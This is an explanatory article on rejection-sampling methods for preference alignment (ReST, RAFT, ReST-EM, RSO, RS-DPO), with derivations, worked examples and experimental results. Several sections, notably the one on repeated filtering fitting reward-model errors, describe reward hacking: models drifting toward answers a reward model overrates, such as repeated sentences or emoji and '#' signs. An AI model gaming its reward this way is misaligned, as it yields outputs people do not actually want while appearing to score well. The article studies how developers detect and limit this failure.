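# Rejection sampling for preference data in language-model alignment: ReST, RSO and reward-gap filtering compared

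## Background: reward models, preference pairs and two meanings of rejection sampling

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers make a language model more likely to give the kind of answer people want. It uses comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. These comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train a second model to imitate the person's judgement. They then sample many answers to each prompt from the language model, score them all with the second model, and train the language model on a selection.

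Three methods from 2023 and 2024 differ mainly in how they select training data. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, fine-tuned a model on answers that scored above a rising reward threshold. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, introduced RSO, which samples training pairs from an estimate of the policy that training aims for. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, kept pairs whose reward gap exceeded a threshold. All three methods are called "rejection sampling", but the phrase has two meanings, and only RSO fits the older one.

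### The SFT policy and the reward model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying those probabilities along an answer y gives the probability of the whole answer to a prompt x. Researchers call the resulting distribution over answers a policy and write it π(y | x). Developers first pretrain the model on a great mass of text. Then they fine-tune it on prompts with good answers attached, lowering the next-token loss

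L = −log π(y | x) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gives each token of the good answer a high probability. This step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the model that comes out of it is the SFT policy, π_sft. All three methods draw their candidate answers from that model, at least to begin with.

Training a model only to imitate human text can teach it to repeat human mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should learn about the misconception without repeating it in half of its answers. Comparisons help because they include worse answers as well as better ones.

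A reward model turns comparisons into scores. It is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r(x, y); developers often build it by adding one layer on top of the SFT model. Nobody has true scores to train it on, only people's choices, and the bridge between the two is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

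Under this formula, the chance that a person prefers the first answer is the sigmoid of its reward minus the second answer's reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives 62%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. In *Lecture 2* of his course on training with human feedback, Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every reward does not change the probabilities, because only differences enter the formula. He also calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

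*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the sigmoid of the score difference between two answers predicts how often a reward model picks the answer people picked. For models trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, accuracy followed the sigmoid closely. With harmlessness comparisons mixed in, the models were slightly under-confident. These results support reading a reward gap as a probability, as long as the answers resemble the training data. On comparisons that people had written by hand, the same kind of model was sometimes confidently wrong. In the worst case, it strongly favoured a fluent but erroneous account of American presidential elections over a plain admission of not knowing. The human labels are also noisy, as Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63%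 of the time.

A pointwise reward model scores one answer at a time. A pairwise reward model takes two answers and returns the probability that the first is better. RS-DPO uses a pointwise model, and RSO uses a pairwise one.

### The target policy

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to train the policy for the highest reward it can reach. This tends to go wrong. The reward model is reliable only near the answers it learned from, and hard optimisation finds odd answers that score well and read badly, a failure known as reward hacking. The standard objective therefore puts a price on distance from the starting model:

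maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_sft), with y drawn from π

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's own answers, of log [π(y | x) / π_sft(y | x)]. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy moves probability onto answers that the SFT policy rarely gave. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily.

This objective has an exact solution, the target policy:

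π_target(y | x) = π_sft(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The target policy, π_target, multiplies each answer's probability under the SFT policy by the exponential of its reward over β, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the objective for a given prompt equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence from π to π_target. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π is the target policy, so no other policy does as well.

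Suppose the SFT policy gives two answers equally often and one scores a point higher. At β = 1, the target policy gives the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. The target policy approaches the SFT policy as β grows, and puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer as β approaches zero. The convention for β varies between papers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses exp(βr), so a large β there means aggressive optimisation.

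The target policy includes Z(x), a sum over every answer the model could give, which is infeasible to compute. DPO avoids computing this sum by making it cancel, and rejection sampling in the statistical sense doesn't require its value.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the target policy inside out. Solving it for the reward gives β log [π_target(y | x) / π_sft(y | x)] + β log Z(x). They put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, and since both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, the two Z(x) terms subtract away. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with no reward model in it. This is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For a preference pair with chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, the loss is

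L_DPO = −log σ( γ log [π(y_w | x) / π_sft(y_w | x)] − γ log [π(y_l | x) / π_sft(y_l | x)] )

Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability relative to the starting model. The loss falls as the chosen answer's logarithm rises relative to the rejected answer's. Before the first training step both logarithms are zero, so every pair has the same loss, log 2 or about 0.69. After that, the gradient gives more weight to pairs the policy still orders wrongly than to those it orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

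The derivation uses β in place of γ, as do most papers on DPO. Liu and colleagues use separate symbols because RSO needs one number to control how answers are sampled and another to scale the loss.

The DPO loss can be applied to any set of labelled pairs. Rafailov and colleagues recommend reusing public collections of human comparisons, whose answers may come from models quite different from the one being trained. RSO and RS-DPO use this flexibility to generate new pairs and label them with the reward model.

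### Two meanings of rejection sampling

In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to draw from a distribution p that is hard to sample, using a distribution q that is easy to sample. It requires a constant M large enough that M · q(y) is at least p(y) for every y. The method draws y from q and accepts it with probability p(y) / (M · q(y)); otherwise it discards y and draws again. The accepted draws follow p exactly, and on average one draw in M is accepted. The method still works if p contains an unknown factor such as Z(x), since M can absorb it.

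For example, a model might give answers A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, when the target probabilities are 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. (At β = 1, this is the target policy when A scores 0.69 more than the other two.) The ratio of p to q is 1.5 for A and 0.75 for B and C, so M is 1.5. Rejection sampling therefore always accepts A and accepts B or C with probability 1/2. Two thirds of the draws are accepted, and half of those are A.

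In language-model papers, "rejection sampling" usually has a simpler meaning, which is to sample N answers, score them, and keep the best one (best-of-N) or the best k (top-k-over-N). This method has no acceptance probability or chosen target distribution. With the three answers above, best-of-N selects A 56% of the time when N = 2, 80% when N = 4, and almost always when N = 16, but no value of N makes it select A exactly half the time.

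Best-of-N generally doesn't match the target policy because the two reweight answers differently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that best-of-N multiplies an answer's original probability by N·F^(N−1), where F is the answer's reward percentile. The target policy multiplies it by an exponential of the reward. Best-of-N therefore depends only on ranks, so if the top answer's lead grows from 0.1 to 10, best-of-N makes the same choice, but the target policy changes a great deal. In a three-answer illustration in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), best-of-N remains far from the target policy until N reaches about 50. The paper proposes picking one of the N answers at random, with weights exp(r/λ), where λ plays the role of β. The KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the target policy then shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

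Many papers compute the KL divergence between best-of-N and the starting model as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be far smaller. For example, if a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, but the formula's value keeps growing with N.

Liu and colleagues show that as β goes to zero, statistical rejection sampling accepts only the answers with the highest reward, which makes it equivalent to top-k-over-N. They consider this a weakness of top-k-over-N, since using it means trusting the reward model without restraint.

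The loose sense spread between 2021 and 2023 through three widely read papers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI paper on answering questions with a web browser, listed "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)" among its training methods, although the method involved no extra training. The researchers sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and returned the one the reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best of 64 to the plain model's answer 68% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

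Bai and colleagues used the technique the following year to collect data. They usually sampled 16 replies, ranked them with a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and showed the top-ranked ones to crowdworkers, who supplied 52,000 new helpfulness comparisons. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta fine-tuned the model itself on the top-ranked replies. Until the fourth version of the chat model, this was its only method of optimising against the reward model.

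That last use has persisted. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same routine with 10 to 30 samples per prompt, and the survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) records that work on reasoning models also uses the phrase for filtering answers for correctness. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) groups best-of-N, RSO and RS-DPO together as rejection sampling. Khaki and colleagues use the term in one paper both for discarding pairs with a small reward gap and for a baseline that fine-tunes on the best of 16 answers. Lambert writes in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook, that the method has no canonical implementation. It is safer to say "best-of-N" for keeping the best of several samples and "statistical rejection sampling" for the procedure that reproduces a target distribution.

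### Two prompts with eight answers each

A small example makes the methods easier to compare. Someone samples eight answers to an easy prompt and eight to a hard one, and the reward model scores them:

| Prompt | Rewards of the eight answers |
|---|---|
| Easy | 3, 2.5, 2, 1, 0.5, 0, −1, −2 |
| Hard | 0, −0.5, −1, −2, −2.5, −3, −4, −5 |

Each score in the second row is 3 lower than the one above it, so the best answer to the hard prompt scores no higher than the sixth-best answer to the easy one. But the gaps within each prompt are the same, from 0.5 between the top two answers to 5 between the best and the worst. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore gives both prompts the same preference probabilities, 62% for the best answer over the runner-up and 99% for the best over the worst.

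The 3 points do not necessarily mean that the model answers the hard prompt worse. People compared answers only within a prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to all of a prompt's rewards changes neither the predicted preferences nor the target policy. The comparisons therefore cannot determine how high one prompt's scores should be relative to another's.

A selection rule may use that level or ignore it. Lambert compares the two approaches using five prompts with four answers each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt leaves one answer per prompt in the training data. Keeping the five highest-scoring answers overall leaves two answers to one prompt and none to another, and he warns that this rule can favour easy prompts.

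In the table below, t, τ and η are numbers the developer sets, and the reward gap is the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair.

| Method | What it selects | Rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReST | Single answers | Reward above a threshold t, which rises from step to step | Next-token loss |
| RSO | Pairs | Both answers come from an estimate of the target policy, by statistical rejection sampling | DPO loss with its own scale γ, or a hinge loss |
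| RS-DPO | Pairs | σ(reward gap / τ) is greater than η | DPO loss |

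## ReST: fine-tuning on answers above a rising reward threshold

Gulcehre and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research proposed ReST in August 2023 as a less compute-intensive alternative to online reinforcement learning. In online methods, such as the widely used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the model writes a batch of answers, a reward model scores them, and an update changes the model's weights before the next batch is written. This continual sampling takes more compute as models grow. Offline reinforcement learning avoids it by training on a fixed dataset, but the quality of the dataset then limits the quality of the model.

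ReST is a compromise between training on a fixed dataset and sampling new answers throughout training. Developers sample a large dataset from the model, train on it several times, and then sample again from the improved model. Gulcehre and colleagues argue that this saves computation, since several rounds of training reuse the same samples. The model can also improve beyond the quality of its original data, because each new dataset comes from a better model. And since sampling and training are separate stages, developers can inspect the selected answers before training on them and may catch reward hacking early.

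### Grow and Improve

ReST begins with an SFT policy and the dataset D of prompts and human answers used to train it. In the Grow step, developers sample many answers to each prompt in D, score them with a pointwise reward model and add them to D to form a larger dataset, D_g.

The Improve step fine-tunes the model on the part of D_g that scores above a threshold t. The loss is

J(θ) = E[F(x, y; t) · L(x, y; θ)], with (x, y) drawn from D_g

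where θ stands for the model's weights, and F(x, y; t) is 1 if r(x, y) > t and 0 otherwise. L can be any offline loss, but Gulcehre and colleagues got the highest rewards with the ordinary next-token loss. Answers below the threshold contribute nothing, so training never pushes their probability down directly. The human answers in D pass through the same filter, and those with low scores drop out too.

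At the start of an Improve step, the gradient on the sampled answers resembles that of an online method whose reward is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The two become less similar as training continues, because the model changes but the answers still come from its earlier version.

Developers then raise t and repeat the Improve step on the same D_g. Each step fine-tunes the model from the previous step at a lower learning rate, because a higher threshold leaves less data and large models quickly overfit small datasets. After the last Improve step, the model generates a new dataset and the procedure starts over.

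Gulcehre and colleagues rescaled rewards to run from 0 to 1 and used thresholds of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, skipping the lower values in runs with fewer steps. They checked that the average reward in each dataset was no higher than 0.7, so that even the lowest threshold kept only better-than-average answers. A model that learns to reproduce answers scoring above the current model's average must beat that average. A lower threshold would also raise the average by removing the worst answers, but the gain could be tiny, and the training data would still include below-average answers.

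Leaving the human answers aside, a model that fitted the filtered data perfectly would follow

π_new(y | x) = π(y | x) · F(x, y; t) / Z(x)

This has the same form as the target policy, with F in place of exp(r/β). Unlike exp(r/β), F gives an answer just above the threshold the same weight as one far above it, and gives an answer just below it no weight. Raising the threshold in steps makes the weighting less abrupt, because the best answers pass every filter and the model trains on them again each time.

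### One threshold for easy and hard prompts

The two prompts from the background section illustrate the effect of a single threshold. Their rewards run from −5 to 3. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rewards average about 0.53 across all sixteen answers, and the best answer to the hard prompt gets 0.625.

At t = 0.7, the filter keeps four answers to the easy prompt and none to the hard one. It keeps three of the easy prompt's answers at 0.8, two at 0.9, and only the best one at 0.95 and 0.99. All five Improve steps therefore include the easy prompt's best answer but no sampled answer to the hard prompt. The argument for starting above the mean does not hold here, because the model gets no new examples for the hard prompt and there is no particular reason to expect it to improve on that prompt. The excluded answers are not necessarily worse, since the 3-point difference between the two prompts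 is arbitrary.

Gulcehre and colleagues recognised that a global threshold could leave harder sentences without training data, and tried setting a separate threshold for each one. One version keeps the answers above a chosen percentile of the scores for that prompt. Keeping the top quarter in the example selects the answers with rewards 3 and 2.5 for the easy prompt, and 0 and −0.5 for the hard one. Another version places the threshold between the prompt's mean and maximum reward:

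t(x) = m · (maximum reward for x) + (1 − m) · (mean reward for x)

With m = 0.5, the threshold is 1.875 for the easy prompt and −1.125 for the hard one, and three answers to each prompt pass. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards does not change which of its answers pass.

In a German–English translation experiment, rewards rose with the percentile, but the gains became small after the 90th. Both versions performed about as well as the global threshold, so losing hard prompts did little harm to average reward. This may not carry over to a chat model, whose prompts range from arithmetic to personal advice and may differ much more in their typical scores.

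### RAFT and ReST-EM

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) proposed RAFT, a closely related method, four months before ReST. RAFT differs from ReST in which answers it keeps and which model it restarts from. It fine-tunes the model on the best of K answers to each prompt, then repeats with the updated model until the reward stops rising.

Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT as a special case of ReST, with one Improve step per Grow step and a threshold at a fixed quantile of the current rewards. That description fits a variant that Dong and colleagues call global ranking, which ranks answers to all prompts together and keeps the top share. Dong and colleagues preferred to rank within each prompt because they considered comparisons across prompts meaningless. In the example, RAFT with K = 8 keeps the best answer to each prompt. With global ranking, keeping the top eighth of all sixteen answers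 would select two answers to the easy prompt and none to the hard one.

RAFT raised the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.77 to 2.29 with K = 32, compared with 2.08 for PPO. Human judges also compared RAFT with two PPO models on 100 prompts each. They preferred RAFT's answer to the first model's on 66 prompts and the first model's on 14. Against the second model, they preferred RAFT's answer on 44 prompts and PPO's on 32. The rest were ties.

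In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) adapted ReST to problems with checkable answers. Their method, ReST-EM, gives a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Every threshold between 0 and 1 then selects the same solutions, so raising it would change nothing, and each round has only one Improve step. To stop easy problems from dominating the data, they kept at most ten correct solutions per problem.

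ReST-EM also leaves human solutions out of the training data and restarts from the original base model in every round, whereas ReST continues from its latest model. Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing on APPS, a collection of programming problems. The two did about equally well on APPS, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a coding benchmark outside the training data.

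The letters EM stand for expectation-maximization, a standard method in statistics for fitting a model with unobserved variables. Suppose O = 1 means that an answer is good. For any distribution q over answers,

log p(O = 1 | x) ≥ E[log p(O = 1 | x, y)] − KL(q ‖ π), with y drawn from q

Sampling and filtering set q proportional to π(y | x) · p(O = 1 | x, y), which raises the right-hand side. Fine-tuning on the selected answers then raises it further by moving π closer to q. Setting p(O = 1 | x, y) to 1 for answers that pass the reward threshold t and 0 for the rest gives ReST's filter. Making it proportional to exp(r/β) instead gives the target policy.

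### The translation experiments

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation, where good automatic scoring models already existed. They used two public benchmarks, IWSLT 2014 (German to English) and WMT 2020 (Chinese to English), and an internal English-to-Chinese dataset. The translation models were small, with six encoder and six decoder layers. The reward model, Metric X, scored each translation against its source sentence, without using a human translation.

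Average rewards on IWSLT 2014, on a scale of 0 to 100, were as follows:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised model | 70.9 |
| ReST, one Grow step, no Improve steps | 71.9 |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO) | 71.6 |

Training on unfiltered samples gained only one point, so most of the improvement came from the filter. The second Grow step added 5.3 points here but only 0.8 on the internal dataset. With best-of-N sampling at inference, the best ReST model used fewer than ten samples per sentence to match the reward that the supervised model reached with 200.

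Gulcehre and colleagues also looked at BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, to see whether higher rewards came with worse translations. The PPO model's BLEU score fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. They took the fall as a possible sign of reward hacking. But the PPO model's reward had risen by less than a point, and a model that exploits a reward model usually scores much higher on it. A badly tuned PPO run would explain the results equally well, so this comparison is weak evidence that ReST resists reward hacking better.

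### When repeated filtering fits the reward model's errors

The main objection to ReST is that an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The threshold keeps both kinds, and as it rises, overrated answers can make up a larger share of what remains. Fine-tuning then makes overrated answers more common in the next dataset and moves the model further from the answers that the reward model scores reliably.

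The human ratings in the ReST paper fit this account. Raters scored translations from 0 to 6, and every ReST variant beat the supervised model. But raters did not give the highest scores to the variants with the highest rewards. A second Grow step raised rewards further, yet Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that one Grow step was best by human judgement. A variant whose loss penalised KL divergence from the supervised model did well with human raters, although the plain next-token loss produced higher rewards.

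"Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling" also reports two faults in the reward model. Repeating a sentence in a translation sometimes raised its score, whatever the quality of the original translation. Translations that people rated 3 or lower received widely varying rewards, perhaps because the reward model had trained mostly on good translations.

Dong and colleagues saw a cruder failure in an early version of RAFT. Their reward model overrated answers containing emoji and the # sign, and the language model soon began using both often. They noticed because the selected answers had suddenly become less diverse, and they fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected answers. This supports the claim that a separate selection stage makes reward hacking easier to spot, at least when the hacking is this visible in the text.

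Dong and colleagues then measured the effect, using a 3-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. They trained language models against smaller, less accurate reward models and tracked both scores. Both rose at first, but later the stand-in's score fell while the training score kept rising or levelled off. This happened with both RAFT and PPO, and it was much milder when the training reward model agreed more closely with the stand-in. They recommend stopping training early, since the decline usually began when growth in the training reward slowed or stalled.

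Adding random noise to the rewards hardly changed RAFT's progress, since the selected answers were still much better than average. Systematic errors, such as the credit for emoji, do more damage because they favour the same kind of answer every time.

### Does keeping the original data help?

Gulcehre and colleagues keep the original human data in the training mixture so that the model does not drift too far from it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) offers mathematical support for this idea by studying a model that trains repeatedly on its own selected outputs. In each round, the model generates K candidates, and one is selected with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The next model trains on the selected candidates.

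Without original data, the average reward rises towards the maximum and the variation in reward disappears. When K is very large, t rounds of this process have the same effect as the standard objective with β = 1/t. One round is therefore a mild adjustment, but ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1, which leaves little penalty for moving away from the starting model. ReST uses a hard cut-off instead of these weighted draws, so the numbers do not apply to it exactly.

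Adding original data in every round limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the original distribution then stays below a fixed bound, regardless of the number of rounds, and that the average reward still ends up higher than at the start. The proof requires the selected outputs to make up less than 1/K of the training mixture.

This guarantee probably doesn't cover ReST as Gulcehre and colleagues ran it. On IWSLT 2014 they sampled 100 translations for each source sentence, so if all examples counted equally, human translations made up about 1% of the data before filtering. The human translations also had to pass the reward threshold, whereas the proof assumes that the original data enter unfiltered. If the reward model consistently overrated some feature, filtering would remove human answers that lack it, which are the most useful examples for correcting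 the fault.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extended the analysis to cases where a different, misleading reward determines some of the selections. They prove that the true reward still rises if it correlates positively with the misleading one across the current model's outputs. If the correlation is negative, this is no longer guaranteed, and adding real data does not restore the guarantee. The condition depends on the current model's outputs, so a reward model could meet it for the SFT policy's answers and fail it several rounds later, when the answers look different.

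### Does retraining the reward model help?

Gulcehre and colleagues also suggest, as future work, collecting human judgements on the latest model's answers between Grow steps and using them to update the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this idea with PPO in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the current model's answers, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy against it. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the comparisons in place of human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models they trained had 70 or 160 million.

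Retraining the reward model helped a good deal. After one round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at similar distances. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones. Gains faded after three rounds for most methods, and a little over-optimisation remained after four.

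Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting from the SFT policy each round gave the most reliable results. When they continued from the latest policy, over-optimisation in the second round did lasting damage, and the average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. ReST also continues from its latest model, while ReST-EM restarts. However, the experiments used tiny models and PPO with a very weak KL penalty, which may drift faster than fine-tuning on selected answers, so we can infer little from them about how many rounds ReST can safely run. The results still suggest that a developer who plans several rounds should both update the reward model and restart from the SFT policy.

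### Limits that remain when the reward is accurate

More rounds don't always help, even when a program checks the answers. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM made most of its progress in the first round. Later rounds brought small gains on MATH, a set of competition problems, but on APPS the second round made test results worse, although performance on the training problems kept improving. They suspect overfitting, since APPS supplied only 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites their work in its discussion of model collapse, the loss of diversity that comes from training on generated data, and recommends mixing in human data. If overfitting is the cause, a wider range of problems should help more than mixing in human data.

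On MATH, several rounds of training worked better than one round with a larger sample from the starting model. One round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3% accuracy, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. The differences are small, but they fit Gulcehre and colleagues' argument that an improved model generates better training data.

Repeated selection can also unintentionally narrow the range of outputs. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on its own outputs, selecting images that a classifier could identify with confidence. The reward did not specify what the images should show, but the classifier was more confident about some of the ten categories, so those became more common and others became rarer. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even and the average reward still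 rose for a time.

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that using more than one reward function, like adding real data, can preserve variety. In its analysis, each selection uses one of two reward functions, chosen at random. If the two favour clearly different outputs, the model continues to produce both kinds, roughly in proportion to how often each reward is used. Applying this to ReST would mean replacing the single reward model with several that represent different preferences. This would not correct an error that they all share.

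Filtering may still preserve more variety than online reinforcement learning. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) compared the two for training models to shorten mathematical proofs. Online training gave better results from a single attempt, but repeated filtering and fine-tuning did better when the best of 32 attempts was kept. A developer who plans to use best-of-N sampling afterwards might therefore prefer filtering.

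Recent work still uses both the original cycle and parts of it. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) includes a version that generates answers, filters them by reward and fine-tunes on those that pass. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses the filter to choose starting points for online training. It keeps the opening of a selected answer, and the current model writes a new continuation, which receives its own reward. The model can thus reuse promising openings without imitating the rest of an old answer.

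## RSO: sampling training pairs from an estimate of the target policy

ReST's threshold treats all answers above it alike and can leave a hard prompt with no new training data. RSO replaces the threshold with an acceptance probability that depends on how far an answer scores below the best answer to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues, at Google Research and Google DeepMind, proposed RSO as an improvement on DPO.

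### The argument for sampling from the target policy

Liu and colleagues treat DPO as a statistical estimation problem. The target policy is the unknown, the labelled pairs are the data, and training fits the policy that makes the labels most probable. They argue that the pairs should therefore come from the target policy. Public collections of human comparisons don't meet this condition, because their answers come from a mixture of other models. Pairs sampled from the SFT policy are closer, but they still don't follow the target policy's distribution.

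People cannot label answers from the target policy before anyone has built it. But a reward model and the SFT policy together define an estimate of the target policy. Developers can sample answers from this estimate and use the reward model to label the resulting pairs. Liu and colleagues add that comparing two answers is easier to learn than writing a good one, so they expect a policy to learn more from an explicit reward model than from the human comparisons alone.

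The statistical argument is weaker than it sounds. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a preference probability for any two answers, wherever they came from, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula behind DPO does not depend on how the answers were distributed. With unlimited labelled pairs covering every possible answer, and a policy flexible enough to fit them, training would recover the target policy no matter how the pairs were sampled.

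No real dataset comes close to that. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as a central problem with existing methods, which converge to the target policy only if the data evenly covers all prompts and answers. With limited data, a policy fits best where there are many pairs. Pairs from the SFT policy mostly compare mediocre answers that the target policy would rarely give, so they provide little information about how to rank good answers. This is the practical argument for RSO, but it has to be tested by experiment. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, pairs from the estimated target policy trained better models than pairs from the other two sources.

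Sampling from the target policy is not the right choice in every arrangement. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) analyses a case in which the chosen answers come from the SFT policy and the rejected ones from some other distribution. The source of an answer then determines its label, and DPO reaches a given target policy only if the rejected answers follow a distribution proportional to

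π_sft(y | x) · [π_sft(y | x) / π_target(y | x)]^γ

This favours answers that the target policy gives less often than the SFT policy does, the opposite of RSO's choice. The two results don't conflict, because in RSO the reward model assigns the labels, so the source of the pairs affects which comparisons the policy learns from but not which answer wins each one.

### The acceptance rule

Rejection sampling needs the ratio of the target distribution to the distribution that supplies the draws. In RSO the SFT policy supplies the draws, so the ratio follows from the formula for the target policy:

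π_target(y | x) / π_sft(y | x) = exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The constant M must be at least as large as this ratio for every answer. The smallest M that qualifies is the ratio for the highest-scoring answer, whose reward is r_max:

M = exp(r_max / β) / Z(x)

The acceptance probability is the ratio divided by M. Both contain Z(x), which cancels:

P(accept y) = exp((r(x, y) − r_max) / β)

The algorithm draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and accepts the answer if u is below this probability. It always accepts the best answer. An answer that scores one point lower is accepted 14% of the time at β = 0.5 and 37% of the time at β = 1.

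As in any rejection sampling, the accepted answers follow the target policy, and the overall acceptance rate is 1/M. Here 1/M is the average of exp((r − r_max)/β) over the SFT policy's answers, so few answers are accepted when β is small or when a handful of unusual answers score far above the rest.

### Scores from a pairwise reward model

The rule requires a score for each answer, but RSO's reward model only compares answers. Liu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model to take a prompt and two answers, A and B, and output the letter of the better one. The probability it assigns to the letter A is used as the probability that the first answer is better. They randomly swapped the order of the answers to remove any position bias. On held-out comparisons, the model matched the human label 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for dialogue.

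To get a score, they choose one random answer from the SFT policy as a baseline, y_b, and set its reward to 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability ρ that an answer beats the baseline is then the sigmoid of the answer's own reward. Inverting the sigmoid gives

r(x, y) = log [ρ / (1 − ρ)]

An answer with a 50% chance of beating the baseline scores 0, one with an 88% chance scores about 2, and one with a 99% chance scores 4.6.

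If the reward model obeyed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the choice of baseline would not matter, because changing it would add the same constant to every score for a prompt, and the acceptance rule uses only differences between scores. But a weak baseline can push many probabilities close to 1, where small errors turn into large differences in score. For example, raising ρ from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 2.3 points, which at β = 0.5 makes acceptance about 100 times as likely. Liu and colleagues mention that comparing all the candidates with one another could give more reliable scores, but leave this for future work.

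### From 64 candidates to four pairs

Liu and colleagues sample 64 answers to each prompt and keep eight. In each pass, the algorithm sets r_max to the highest reward in the pool and tests the candidates one after another. It then removes the accepted answers from the pool and starts another pass with the new maximum. It stops as soon as it has eight answers.

Recomputing the maximum guarantees progress, since the best remaining answer always has an acceptance probability of 1. Removing accepted answers keeps the eight distinct, because comparing an answer with itself gives the policy no training signal. The eight answers form four pairs. The reward model picks the better answer in each pair, and the policy trains on these labeled pairs.

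Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of candidates goes to infinity, this procedure produces distinct samples from the target policy that the reward model defines. That policy is only an estimate of the one that true human preferences would define. If the reward model overrates some feature, the samples will reflect that error even when the sampling is accurate.

The implementation also differs from the theory in small ways. The code stores candidates by their text, so an answer that the SFT policy gives ten times enters the pool only once. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, but for short answers this discards information about how often the policy gives each one. Liu and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. This makes the candidate distribution sharper than the SFT policy, so the accepted answers approximate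 a sharpened version of the target policy.

### The two example prompts

In the background section's example, the best answer scores 3 for the easy prompt and 0 for the hard one, and the other seven fall short of it by the same amounts in both. The first-pass acceptance probabilities are therefore identical:

| Points below the best answer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
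| Acceptance at β = 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |
| Acceptance at β = 5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

At β = 0.5, the first pass accepts 1.5 of the eight answers on average, and about half the time it accepts only the best one. The second pass then measures every answer against the second-best answer, which raises the third-best answer's chance of being accepted from 14% to 37%. At β = 5, the first pass accepts more than five answers on average, and it accepts the worst one more than a third of the time.

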